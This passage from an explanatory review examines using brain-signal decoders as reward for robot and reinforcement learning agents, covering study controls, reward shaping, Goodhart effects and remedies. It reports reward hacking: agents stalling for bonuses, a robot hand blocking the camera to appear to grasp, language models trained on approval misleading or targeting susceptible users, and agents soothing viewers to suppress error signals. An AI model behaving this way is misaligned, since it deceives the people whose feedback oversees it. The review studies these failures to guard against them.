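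The score helped most when the agent received it from the start of training. It still helped somewhat if the agent had already reached a success rate of 20 percent, but not if the rate was higher. This suggests that neural scores are useful mainly for getting an agent started, after which it can learn from the ordinary reward.

The main learning curves use the best value of β, a setting that the baseline doesn't have. Even if four values of β worked equally well, the best result would be about one standard error above their average by chance. This could explain some of the smaller gains, such as those from priorities.

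### The noise test

To check that the improvement came from the neural signal, Santaniello and colleagues corrupted the decoder's output. They flipped a classifier's answer with probability τ, or shifted a regressor's output by a random amount between 0 and 1. As the noise increased, the performance of agents whose Q-values had been changed fell toward the baseline. Agents whose reward had been changed were unaffected, since they had gained little to begin with. Santaniello and colleagues conclude that the neural signal directly caused the improvements.

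The test shows that the agents benefited from correct scores, but it can't show that the decoder got those scores from brain activity. If a decoder had memorized the correct label for every recording, flipping its answers would have hurt the agents in the same way.

One of their comparisons also weakens the conclusion. With τ = 0.5, the two-class decoder performed about as well as the three-class decoder in the passive and pooled conditions, even though flipping a yes-or-no answer half the time makes it random. The three-class decoder still beat the baseline in most passive conditions, so some of the advantage may remain even when the predicted class contains no information. The formula could be responsible, because it changes the size of the Q-values whatever the decoder predicts. The comparison is only approximate, but the study should have included an agent with random scores as a second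 baseline.

### Did the decoder already know the answers?

Santaniello and colleagues trained their decoders on "all available participant data" and then used them to score recordings from the same dataset. They don't report excluding the training recordings, so the training data probably included the correct labels for many, and perhaps all, of the steps the decoders scored.

If the decoder scores windows it was trained on, the scores could be much more accurate than the published test results. On the AAAI paper's test windows, the two-class decoder for people watching the robot was right about 72 percent of the time. If, for example, it is right 95 percent of the time on its training windows, and those make up 60 percent of the windows it scores, its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 72, or about 86 percent. If all the scored windows come from the training set, its accuracy is 95 percent.

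In that case, the score partly reproduces the true labels, and an agent should learn faster when it is given labels for which recorded actions were good. A real user would produce new, unlabeled brain signals, so the decoder would have no memorized labels to reproduce.

The study lacks a control in which the decoder is trained without data from the people or episodes it scores. With 21 participants, the researchers could train 21 decoders, each on 20 people, and use each one to score only the person left out. To test a system that each user calibrates, they could instead train on some of a person's episodes and score the others.

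The noise test suggests what to expect with new people. If a decoder with accuracy a has its answers flipped with probability τ, its new accuracy is a(1 − τ) + (1 − a)τ. For new people who watched the robot, accuracy was 0.54. Reducing an accuracy of 0.72 to that level takes a τ of about 0.41, which is close to a coin toss, so most of the gain would probably disappear.

Another useful control would replace the brain recordings with random numbers. The researchers could train a decoder to predict the true labels from these numbers, use it to score the same examples, and train an agent on those scores. If this agent also beat the baseline, memorized labels would be enough to explain the improvement.

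Even with these controls, the method still needs to be tested across tasks. The labels came from ten policies that could already perform the cube task, and anyone with those policies doesn't need to train another agent for it. A decoder would be useful if it could be trained on one task and then guide an agent on another that has no good policy.

### Robots that learned from live EEG

EEG researchers tried a graded reward much earlier. *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (Iturrate and colleagues, 2010) proposed using brain responses in place of rewards that are hard to program. According to the review by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, two people watched a simulated robot reach for one of five positions. During calibration, the middle position was correct, the positions next to it counted as small errors, and the outer two as large errors. The decoder distinguished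 large errors from small ones with about 70 percent accuracy for one person and 60 percent for the other.

Each person then chose a target, and the robot received +1 for a response without an error, −0.5 for a small error and −1 for a large one. The robot found the target in 92 percent of runs for one person, after about 70 steps, and in around 75 percent of runs for the other, after about 100 steps.

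It is unclear whether the grading helped, because with five positions and one correct answer, a yes-or-no reward would also lead the robot to the target. In a later experiment by Iturrate's group, four people watched a real robot arm. The decoder separated errors from correct movements with 80 percent accuracy but couldn't separate small errors from large ones, even though the researchers had told participants which was which.

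Iturrate's group later used a simpler reward of +1 or −1 in a study where 12 people watched a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot. The decoder was right about 73.5 percent of the time. The devices reached 12 to 13 targets per run on average, compared with about 2 for random movement.

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used live EEG as the only source of reward. Participants made hand gestures, and a robot had to learn which gesture meant left, right or forward. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no error response and 0 if it found one. The decoder had a balanced accuracy of about 90 percent, and the real robot learned the correct mapping with seven participants.

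These live experiments avoid the main problem with the Tufts study, because the decoder scored responses recorded after it was trained. The tasks in these experiments were much easier, though. In the gesture task, every trial was a single choice among three actions, so the robot never had to learn which of many earlier moves had caused a failure.

Results were worse in a more complex setting. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a study by Luo and colleagues in which 12 people evaluated four simulated robots, including a running cheetah. Luo's team trained a model to predict the reward derived from brain signals. Error detection was about 70 percent accurate, but the robots still learned poorly.

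Akinola and colleagues used EEG more cautiously to train a robot to drive around obstacles. They trained a network to predict which actions would produce a brain response indicating a person's approval, and used it to guide the robot's exploration early in training. The robot later switched to learning from the task reward alone. It performed about as well as a robot trained with a carefully designed reward, but the researchers reported results only for the five of seven participants whose responses they could decode well enough.

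### Recorded EEG and a simulated arm

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm to carry a can past household objects. In addition to its task reward, the arm received a reward of 1 − p, where p is the decoded probability of an error response. They compared this arm with one that received only a sparse reward based on success and collisions, and with another that also received a dense reward for following a good path.

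| Reward | Success early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse plus EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Dense | 6% | 25% | 54% |

This is a large improvement over the sparse reward. Kim's master's thesis reports the same experiment with the same numbers, so it isn't independent evidence. Santaniello and colleagues found that changing the reward had no effect, and they cite the result as consistent with theirs because the EEG condition did about as well as the dense-reward condition. But the EEG condition did far better than the sparse-reward condition, so the two results agree only if the Tufts baseline was already comparable to a dense reward.

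Late in training, the arm's path efficiency was 0.59 with EEG, 0.60 with the sparse reward and 0.74 with the dense one. Kim, Shin and Lee argue that a longer path is expected if the arm keeps clear of objects, as people prefer. But they measured how closely the arm followed a predefined expert path and didn't ask anyone which path they preferred.

In a second study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) tested how much weight to give the EEG signal in the agent's reward. They used an EEG reward of 0.5 − p, where p is the decoded probability of an error, so the reward is positive when an error seems unlikely and negative when one seems likely. They multiplied it by a weight α and added it to a sparse task reward.

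| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The best weight raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the standard deviations were around 40 points. With that much variation, a 15-point difference reaches two standard errors only with about 60 independent runs per condition. Kim, Shin and Jang also conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but average collisions were higher with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than with the sparse reward. In the earlier study, the largest weight tested, 0.7, worked best, so neither paper establishes how much weight EEG should get in general.

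A more basic problem is that the EEG recordings didn't come from people watching either arm. Both studies replayed a public dataset from 12 people. It appears to be one that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, in which people pressed a key to indicate a direction and a real robot turned its head either that way or another way. Because people were responding to the robot's head, their EEG can't show whether a simulated arm has just moved too close to a cereal box.

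Kim, Shin and Jang write that the program streamed the recordings "sequentially", but neither paper explains how it matched them to the arm's actions. If it played them in their original order, the scores were unrelated to what the arm was doing. If it played an error recording whenever the arm made a mistake, it needed a rule for recognizing mistakes, and the useful information came from that rule. The success rate rose from 0 to 39 percent, which is hard to explain with unrelated scores, so the program may well have matched recordings to actions somehow. The experiments would then show that an arm can learn from feedback with realistic decoding errors, but not that people's brains can supply this feedback for such a task.

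### Penalties that keep the best policy

The two studies used slightly different rewards, 1 − p and 0.5 − p. The difference can matter because adding a constant to a reward can change which policy is best.

The potential-based shaping theorem describes additions that are always safe. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with Φ = 0 once the attempt has ended. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt:

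[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term cancels except the one for the starting state. All policies that start there gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

If Φ is V\*, the reward for a step becomes r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). On average this equals the optimal advantage, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), so by the theorem, an agent rewarded only with a penalty equal to the exact gap keeps the same optimal policies. The best possible return is 0, and every mistake lowers the agent's return.

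Researchers can also keep the task reward and subtract the gap from it with a weight w. By the performance difference lemma, the discounted gaps of a policy π add up on average to V\* − V^π, so its new expected return is

V^π − w(V\* − V^π) = (1 + w)V^π − wV\*

The ranking of policies stays the same, but the differences between them grow. In the cube example, going straight to the goal earns 7 and swinging the wrong way first earns 5. With w = 1, the first still earns 7, but the second earns only 3.

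Knox and colleagues examined a case in which researchers use the gap as a reward by accident. If people's preferences depend on regret but researchers model them as depending on reward, the "reward" the algorithm learns is an estimate of the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues found that this mistake does little harm if researchers avoid a particular pitfall, but that it makes training more complicated than necessary. An agent given the optimal advantage doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

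The same shortcut would work for a neural score that accurately measured the gap. But a brain decoder can score only actions that someone has watched. To choose among actions it hasn't tried, the agent would need a second model that predicts the score from the state and the action, much like the network Akinola and colleagues trained.

None of these guarantees apply to action distance, which penalizes even correct routes around an obstacle when the reference policies pass it on different sides. If the penalty is large enough, the agent might take a long detour to avoid the place where the policies differ.

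### Bonuses that reward stalling

The exact gap is zero for a good action, so an agent can't accumulate reward by taking many good actions. With a reward of 1 − p, it can increase its total by taking extra steps, because the reward is never negative.

Suppose each step that looks acceptable earns 0.3, the discount factor is 0.99, and finishing the task earns a reward of 10. An agent that circles forever without causing an error response earns 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30. An agent that finishes after 20 steps earns about 13.6, with about 5.5 from the steps and 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2, from finishing. Circling is therefore the best policy unless the reward for finishing is larger than 30.

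This can happen even if the decoder detects every bad move. Suppose p is 0.1 when the arm moves toward the goal and 0.9 when it moves away. An arm that alternates between the two makes no progress, even though half of its moves are good.

| Reward | Move toward the goal | Move away | Average when alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 − p | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −p | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

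Centering the reward at 0.5 stops the arm from gaining reward by moving back and forth, but it may still gain reward by holding still. If the viewer sees nothing wrong while the arm is still, p may stay at 0.1, and the arm then earns 0.4 per step. In the second Korea University study, the agent with the highest feedback weight had the fewest collisions and the lowest success rate. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that strong feedback made the arm too cautious. An arm that had learned to stall for reward would produce the same pattern, although noise in the decoder's output could also explain the low success rate.

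A reward of −p creates the opposite problem, because it penalizes even good moves. If the arm needs 30 good moves to deliver the cube, the penalties total 3 points. Dropping the cube might bring a penalty of 1 point and end the attempt. Ignoring discounting, the arm does better by dropping the cube unless the reward for delivery is more than 2 points.

If the problem is a constant bonus b per step, researchers can remove the incentive to stall or quit. They can make every attempt last the same number of steps, whether or not the arm has finished, so that every policy collects the same total bonus. They can also add a final reward of b/(1 − γ) whenever an attempt ends, to replace the bonuses the agent will no longer receive. In the example, this final reward is 30. The agent that finishes after 20 steps then collects 30 from the bonuses and the final reward together, the same as the agent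 that circles forever, and it also gets the prize.

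## What can go wrong when an agent maximises the score

Stalling for reward is one example of how a decoder can measure actions fairly accurately and still be a bad training target. A decoder used to compare two finished robots needs to be right, on average, about what those robots do. But an agent in training tries many actions and repeats those that score best, including the ones the decoder overrates most.

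The problem with maximising the neural score is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of the one that matters. The damage from optimising a proxy depends on what kind of errors it contains.

### How much of a good score is real

For this calculation, let a higher score mean a better action. Suppose the score equals the action's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true quality of actions with a given score:

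average quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction is the squared correlation between score and quality. If we measure score and quality each in their own standard deviations, the formula becomes correlation × score. If the squared correlation is 0.8, the correlation is about 0.89, so an action whose score is 3 standard deviations better than average has a true quality about 2.7 standard deviations better than average. If the squared correlation is 0.01, the correlation is 0.1, and the same action is only 0.3 standard deviations better.

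Both cases resemble results from the Tufts fNIRS study, whose regressors had an average R² of about 0.8 with known participants and 0.01 at best with new ones. For a well-calibrated decoder, R² equals the squared correlation, so an R² of 0.01 means a correlation of 0.1. An agent trained on a new person's signals might therefore improve by a tenth as much as its scores do. Training would be inefficient, but a better score would still mean a better action on average.

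Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this also holds for Gaussian errors that depend on quality, as long as quality varies more than the error does. They also found that as the score cutoff rises, the correlation between score and quality among the actions above it shrinks toward zero, even though their average quality keeps rising. Once only excellent actions are left, most of the remaining differences in score come from error.

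### When the decoder is occasionally very wrong

These results assume that huge errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. When errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are much more common. In a brain recording, a clenched jaw or a slipping headband could cause a huge error.

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the decoder's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, but one recording in 1,000 contains an artifact that adds 10 to the score. These artifacts are a simple stand-in for a heavy tail. The table shows what happens if an agent keeps only actions that score above some threshold.

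| Score above | Share of these scores caused by artifacts | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.5 |
| 5 | over 99% | 0.02 |

Selecting slightly more strongly for high scores improves true quality, but selecting even more strongly removes nearly all of that gain. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem, because the squared correlation between this score and true quality is still 0.74.

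*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimizing a proxy becomes useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi later gave an example in which it becomes harmful because large errors tend to occur when quality is low. In their example, quality can't fall below 0 and averages 1 over all actions, but the average approaches 0 among actions with extremely high scores. Something similar could happen with a neural score if viewers stop watching a robot that behaves terribly, because the decoder would then miss the worst behavior.

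It is unclear how heavy-tailed the errors of brain decoders are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two reward models, which are programs that predict how much people will like a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, but a brain decoder's errors have different causes, so this result is weak evidence about neural scores.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the worst outcome in their theory. A reward based on the decoder's probability is bounded, so a single artifact can change it by at most 1. But the agent can still collect that amount repeatedly if it finds a behavior that reliably fools the decoder.

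### Agents that move away from familiar behavior

In practice, the decoder's errors can change during training, because the agent's behavior changes and the decoder may be much less accurate for behavior that was missing from its own training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization pushes a language model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. The Tufts decoders for the robot arm learned from only two kinds of failure, and nobody knows how they would score an arm that held the cube still and trembled slightly.

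*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the model's normal output, the squared correlation between score and acceptability is 0.77, the same as the average R² for watched tasks in the Tufts study. Yet a model trained to maximize the score would always give answer C, the worst of the three.

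*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the same pattern in larger simulations. In each one, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a reasonable base policy. In a traffic simulation, for instance, a higher average speed normally went with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps remained stuck.

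The table shows the true reward (higher is better) for the base policy, for a policy trained on the proxy alone, and for the best policy that also had to stay close to the base policy.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, staying close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
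| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In all five cases, training on the proxy alone gave a worse result than no further training. But these proxies were chosen because they fail in this way, so we can't use the table to estimate how often proxies fail in general.

Gao and colleagues had already shown in 2022 how the failure develops. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled. When they then trained a language model to maximise a small reward model's score, the score it received from the large model rose at first and later fell. Small reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

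More data helps, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point. By this rule, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent. With few comparisons, letting the policy move further adds nothing and risks over-optimization. The experiments used a large reward model instead of people, and brain decoders learn from labeled recordings instead of comparisons, so the formula may not carry over exactly. But a Tufts participant contributed at most 20 minutes of data, which probably can't support much optimization.

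### Two loopholes in the EEG curve

The curve that Iwane and colleagues measured rises with the size of an error up to about 30° and then flattens. This shape suggests two ways an agent could get a better score without doing better. Both are inferences from the curve, and researchers have not observed an agent using either.

The first loophole is at the bottom of the curve, where small errors can add up without a penalty. People began to answer "maybe" at about 8°, so suppose the agent gets no penalty for errors up to this size. If a robot sets off 8° to the left of its target and drives straight for 10 meters, it ends up 10 × sin 8°, or about 1.4 meters, to the left of where it should be, without a penalty for any step.

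An agent could exploit small heading errors only if the viewer judges the robot by its original direction. If the target is visible, the robot's heading gets worse relative to it as the robot approaches. After about 3.4 meters, the heading is 12° off, which is where people began to answer "yes". That threshold is also approximate. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues noticed about 70 percent of 6° rotations on their first day, although they knew that rotations were common and were looking for them. Small errors would be easiest to exploit with a casual viewer and a target that is hard to see.

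The ceiling on the penalty creates the other loophole. Suppose the penalty equals the error in degrees, up to a maximum of 30. A cursor that makes three moves could spread 60° of error evenly over them or put it all into one.

| Errors in three moves | Penalty | Movement wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 20°, 20°, 20° | 60 | 0.18 moves |
| 60°, 0°, 0° | 30 | 0.50 moves |

The single large error wastes nearly three times as much movement but gets half the penalty. Training on this penalty would favor occasional large errors over frequent small ones, which could be dangerous for a robot near a staircase.

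The ceiling is higher in some tasks, and using the decoder's raw output instead of its probability might raise it further. But the reward would then be unbounded, so artifacts could do more damage.

### Influencing the viewer

An agent can also improve its score by changing what the viewer notices or feels. It doesn't need to intend this, because training makes behaviors that improve the score more common, whatever the reason for the improvement.

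An agent can raise its score by doing what the viewer expects, even when another action has a higher return. Suppose a fast but unfamiliar route has a return of 7 and a slow, familiar one has a return of 5. The decoder gives the fast route an error probability of 0.6, because the viewer doesn't understand it, and the slow route 0.1. If the penalty is five times this probability, the fast route scores 7 − 3 = 4 and the slow one scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the agent learns to take the slow route.

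An agent can also raise its score by hiding its mistakes. An arm could drop the cube behind an obstacle, or learn to block the viewer's line of sight. The tomato simulation in the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues is a simple example. A robot has to water tomatoes, but its proxy reward also goes up when it stands in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The robot trained on the proxy alone earned less than half the true reward of the base policy.

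The agent could also lower its penalty by boring, distracting or soothing the viewer. Suppose an attentive viewer's signals produce an average error probability of 0.8 for bad actions and 0.1 for good ones. If 10 percent of the agent's actions are bad, its average penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. A second agent makes three times as many mistakes but has bored the viewer so much that bad actions produce an average of only 0.3. Its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16, which is slightly better. Similarly, a car rewarded for its passenger's calm might learn to play soothing music instead of driving more safely.

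Whether an agent can learn to influence the viewer's state depends on how it is trained. Santaniello and colleagues used stored recordings, so the arm in their study could not affect the viewers' reactions. An agent that learns from a fixed model of those reactions can exploit the model's mistakes, but it can't change a viewer's state, for example by boring them. This becomes a real possibility when the agent learns from live signals, has many possible actions, and is rewarded for effects that appear much later. Zander's cursor used live signals, but it could only choose a direction to jump.

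*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more trouble from more capable agents. It distinguishes objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating a person, from objectives that evaluate outcomes, however they are achieved. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed and slightly wrong outcome tends to do great harm, while a simple or random agent is safe. An agent that learns to maximize a live neural score is in effect pursuing an outcome, even though the score appears to evaluate actions. The outcome is a state of the viewer's brain, which the agent could bring about in many ways.

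Experiments do not clearly show whether more capable agents over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared two language models of different sizes and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more. This result is weak evidence about a robot arm that is still learning to pick up a cube.

### Evidence from approval and from brain responses

Systems that learn from explicit approval provide better evidence of influence. In 2017, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human evaluators to be grasping it.

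Language models can mislead people in subtler ways. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then asked people to check their answers within a few minutes. The training made answers more convincing but not more correct, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a model could learn to single out the most susceptible simulated users and manipulate only them, even if they made up just 2 percent of the total.

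These experiments show that training on a person's judgment can reward the appearance of success, but not that the same thing happens with neural scores. A language model can influence people through arguments and flattery, while a robot arm has far fewer ways to do so. A person can also think again before pressing a button, whereas an error response is over in half a second. That speed makes it harder to talk someone out of the response, but it also means they can't correct a first impression.

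Other researchers have optimized what people see in order to produce a particular brain response. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, showed 10 people a flickering checkerboard in a brain scanner. A reinforcement learning algorithm controlled its contrast and flicker rate, and the algorithm's reward was the response of the primary visual cortex. Each trial had 5 seconds of flicker and 11 seconds of rest. By trial 35, the algorithm preferred the highest contrast in all 20 runs, which agrees with what researchers already knew about this area.

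The result for flicker rate was much less consistent. The algorithm ended at the highest setting in 11 runs and at the lowest in 8, and for five people it chose opposite extremes in their two runs. The algorithm quickly found the strong effect of contrast but may not have found a reliable best flicker rate.

In a 2019 experiment on monkeys, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (*Neural population control via deep image synthesis*) used a computer model of the visual system to design images that drove chosen groups of neurons beyond their usual range. In another monkey experiment that year, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*) evolved images according to how strongly a neuron responded, and the resulting images often produced stronger responses than natural photographs.

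This work shows that an algorithm can find stimuli that change a measured brain response, even when the signal is slow and noisy. It does not show that an agent could suppress a person's error response while still making errors. The stimuli were checkerboards, so viewers had no mistakes to react to, and the visual cortex responds to contrast much more predictably than a viewer responds to a clumsy robot. But Gallitto and colleagues hope to use their method with AI-generated text, video or music to relieve pain and anxiety. If this works, a similar method could presumably make a viewer more relaxed about a robot's mistakes.

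### The person who supplies the signal

A viewer can choose not to press a feedback button, but can't choose to withhold an error response. The participants in Zander's experiment didn't know that they were steering the cursor. Researchers may have a good reason to keep people unaware, because someone who knows that their reactions control a device may try to react in a useful way, which changes the signal. Outside an experiment, however, keeping people unaware would mean using their brain activity for a purpose they don't know about.

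The signal can also reveal information about the person producing it. In the study by Iwane and colleagues, the decoder's output partly predicted how large an error had to be before a given person noticed it. An employer who recorded workers' brain signals to train a robot could therefore learn something about how perceptive each worker was. Meaningful consent would have to cover such uses as well as the recording, and what happens to a trained decoder if the person later withdraws.

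With long-term use, the person may change along with the agent. In the training study by Liu and colleagues, the brain's response to small errors grew over five days of practice intended to make people better at noticing errors. A viewer could also change in a way nobody intended, by slowly becoming used to a robot's mistakes.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which calls for informed consent and the protection of neural data but is not legally binding. In the United States, at least four states had added neural data to their privacy laws by the end of 2025: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025.

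These state laws differ in what they cover. Colorado's applies to neural data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone, which might exclude a decoder that only scores a robot's actions. California's covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems, but not information inferred from nonneural data. EEG seems to qualify, but a company might argue that the blood oxygen fNIRS measures is nonneural, and facial expressions probably fall outside the definition. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. The laws mainly regulate collecting, using and sharing data, and don't directly address whether a company may train an agent to change a person's brain response.

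### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to combine the neural score with a task reward. If the robot in the drift example also loses points for its final distance from the target, an 8° error lowers its total reward even if it goes undetected. But researchers want neural scores partly for preferences that the task reward leaves out, such as keeping clear of household objects, and the task reward can't check the neural score on those. Occasional explicit ratings could, since a person can look at the final result and think about it. However, ratings require some of the effort that neural feedback was supposed to save, and a viewer who misunderstands the robot may give a wrong rating as well as a wrong brain response.

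Researchers can also make the agent cautious when the decoder is uncertain. For example, they could train five decoders and reward the agent according to the least favorable of the five scores. An action that only one decoder overrates then earns no extra reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied a similar idea to language models. The method works less well when all the decoders make the same mistake. Five decoders trained on the same viewers will probably all score a clever but confusing change of grip as an error, because the viewers thought it was one.

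Limiting how far the policy moves from a trusted one is the remedy with the most theory behind it. Language model training usually limits the KL divergence between the new policy's actions and the old one's. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had much the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a robot's normal behavior causes an artifact worth 10,000 points once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand without improving the other attempts. The average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, less than a third of the divergence from changing a 50–50 choice to 60–40.

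Small changes in each action can also add up to a large change in where the agent ends up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limited how much the policy's visits to states and actions could change, as measured by the χ² divergence. This usually worked better than limiting the actions alone. However, the results in the table use the best strength for each limit, which the researchers chose using the true reward, and someone with only a neural score couldn't do that.

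Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation r. If P is the improvement in the proxy and D is the χ² divergence from the reference policy, the true improvement is at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

with both improvements in standard deviations. For a positive P, rearranging this shows that the agent is certain to improve only if D is less than P²/(1 − r²). With a squared correlation of 0.8, D can be up to 5 times P². With 0.01, it can be only 1.01 times P², and since D is never smaller than P², this leaves almost no room. The guarantee also disappears if the agent does anything that the reference policy never does. A beginner robot has to do many such things to become competent.

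Recalibration deals with this more directly. Researchers let the agent train for a while, record people's responses to its new behavior, retrain the decoder and continue. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. For most versions of the method, the gains became smaller after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

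With neural scores, each round of retraining would require new recording sessions and new ground-truth labels. The labels would have to come from policies that remain near-optimal in the unfamiliar situations the agent has reached. Retraining would correct for changes in the viewer's brain response, but not for a viewer who has stopped paying attention, because there would be no response to decode.

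The most cautious option is to train the agent on other feedback and use the score only for audits, in which researchers check from time to time whether viewers' brains respond to the agent as they should. *Better Call Reward* (2026) suggests a related check for language models, which is to track the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. The correlation is near 1 when the proxy works well, and a drop toward 0 suggests over-optimization. Calculating it requires a trustworthy true reward for at least some outputs. The check can also raise false alarms. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that the correlation can fall to zero while true quality is still rising, so researchers should track the average true reward as well.

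An audit stays independent only if its results don't decide which agent is kept, because selecting agents by their score optimises the score even if no agent is trained on it. Suppose a company trains 20 robots of varying quality and sells the one with the best neural score. The best of 20 normally distributed scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the squared correlation between score and quality is 0.01, the chosen robot is on average only about 0.19 standard deviations above average in quality.
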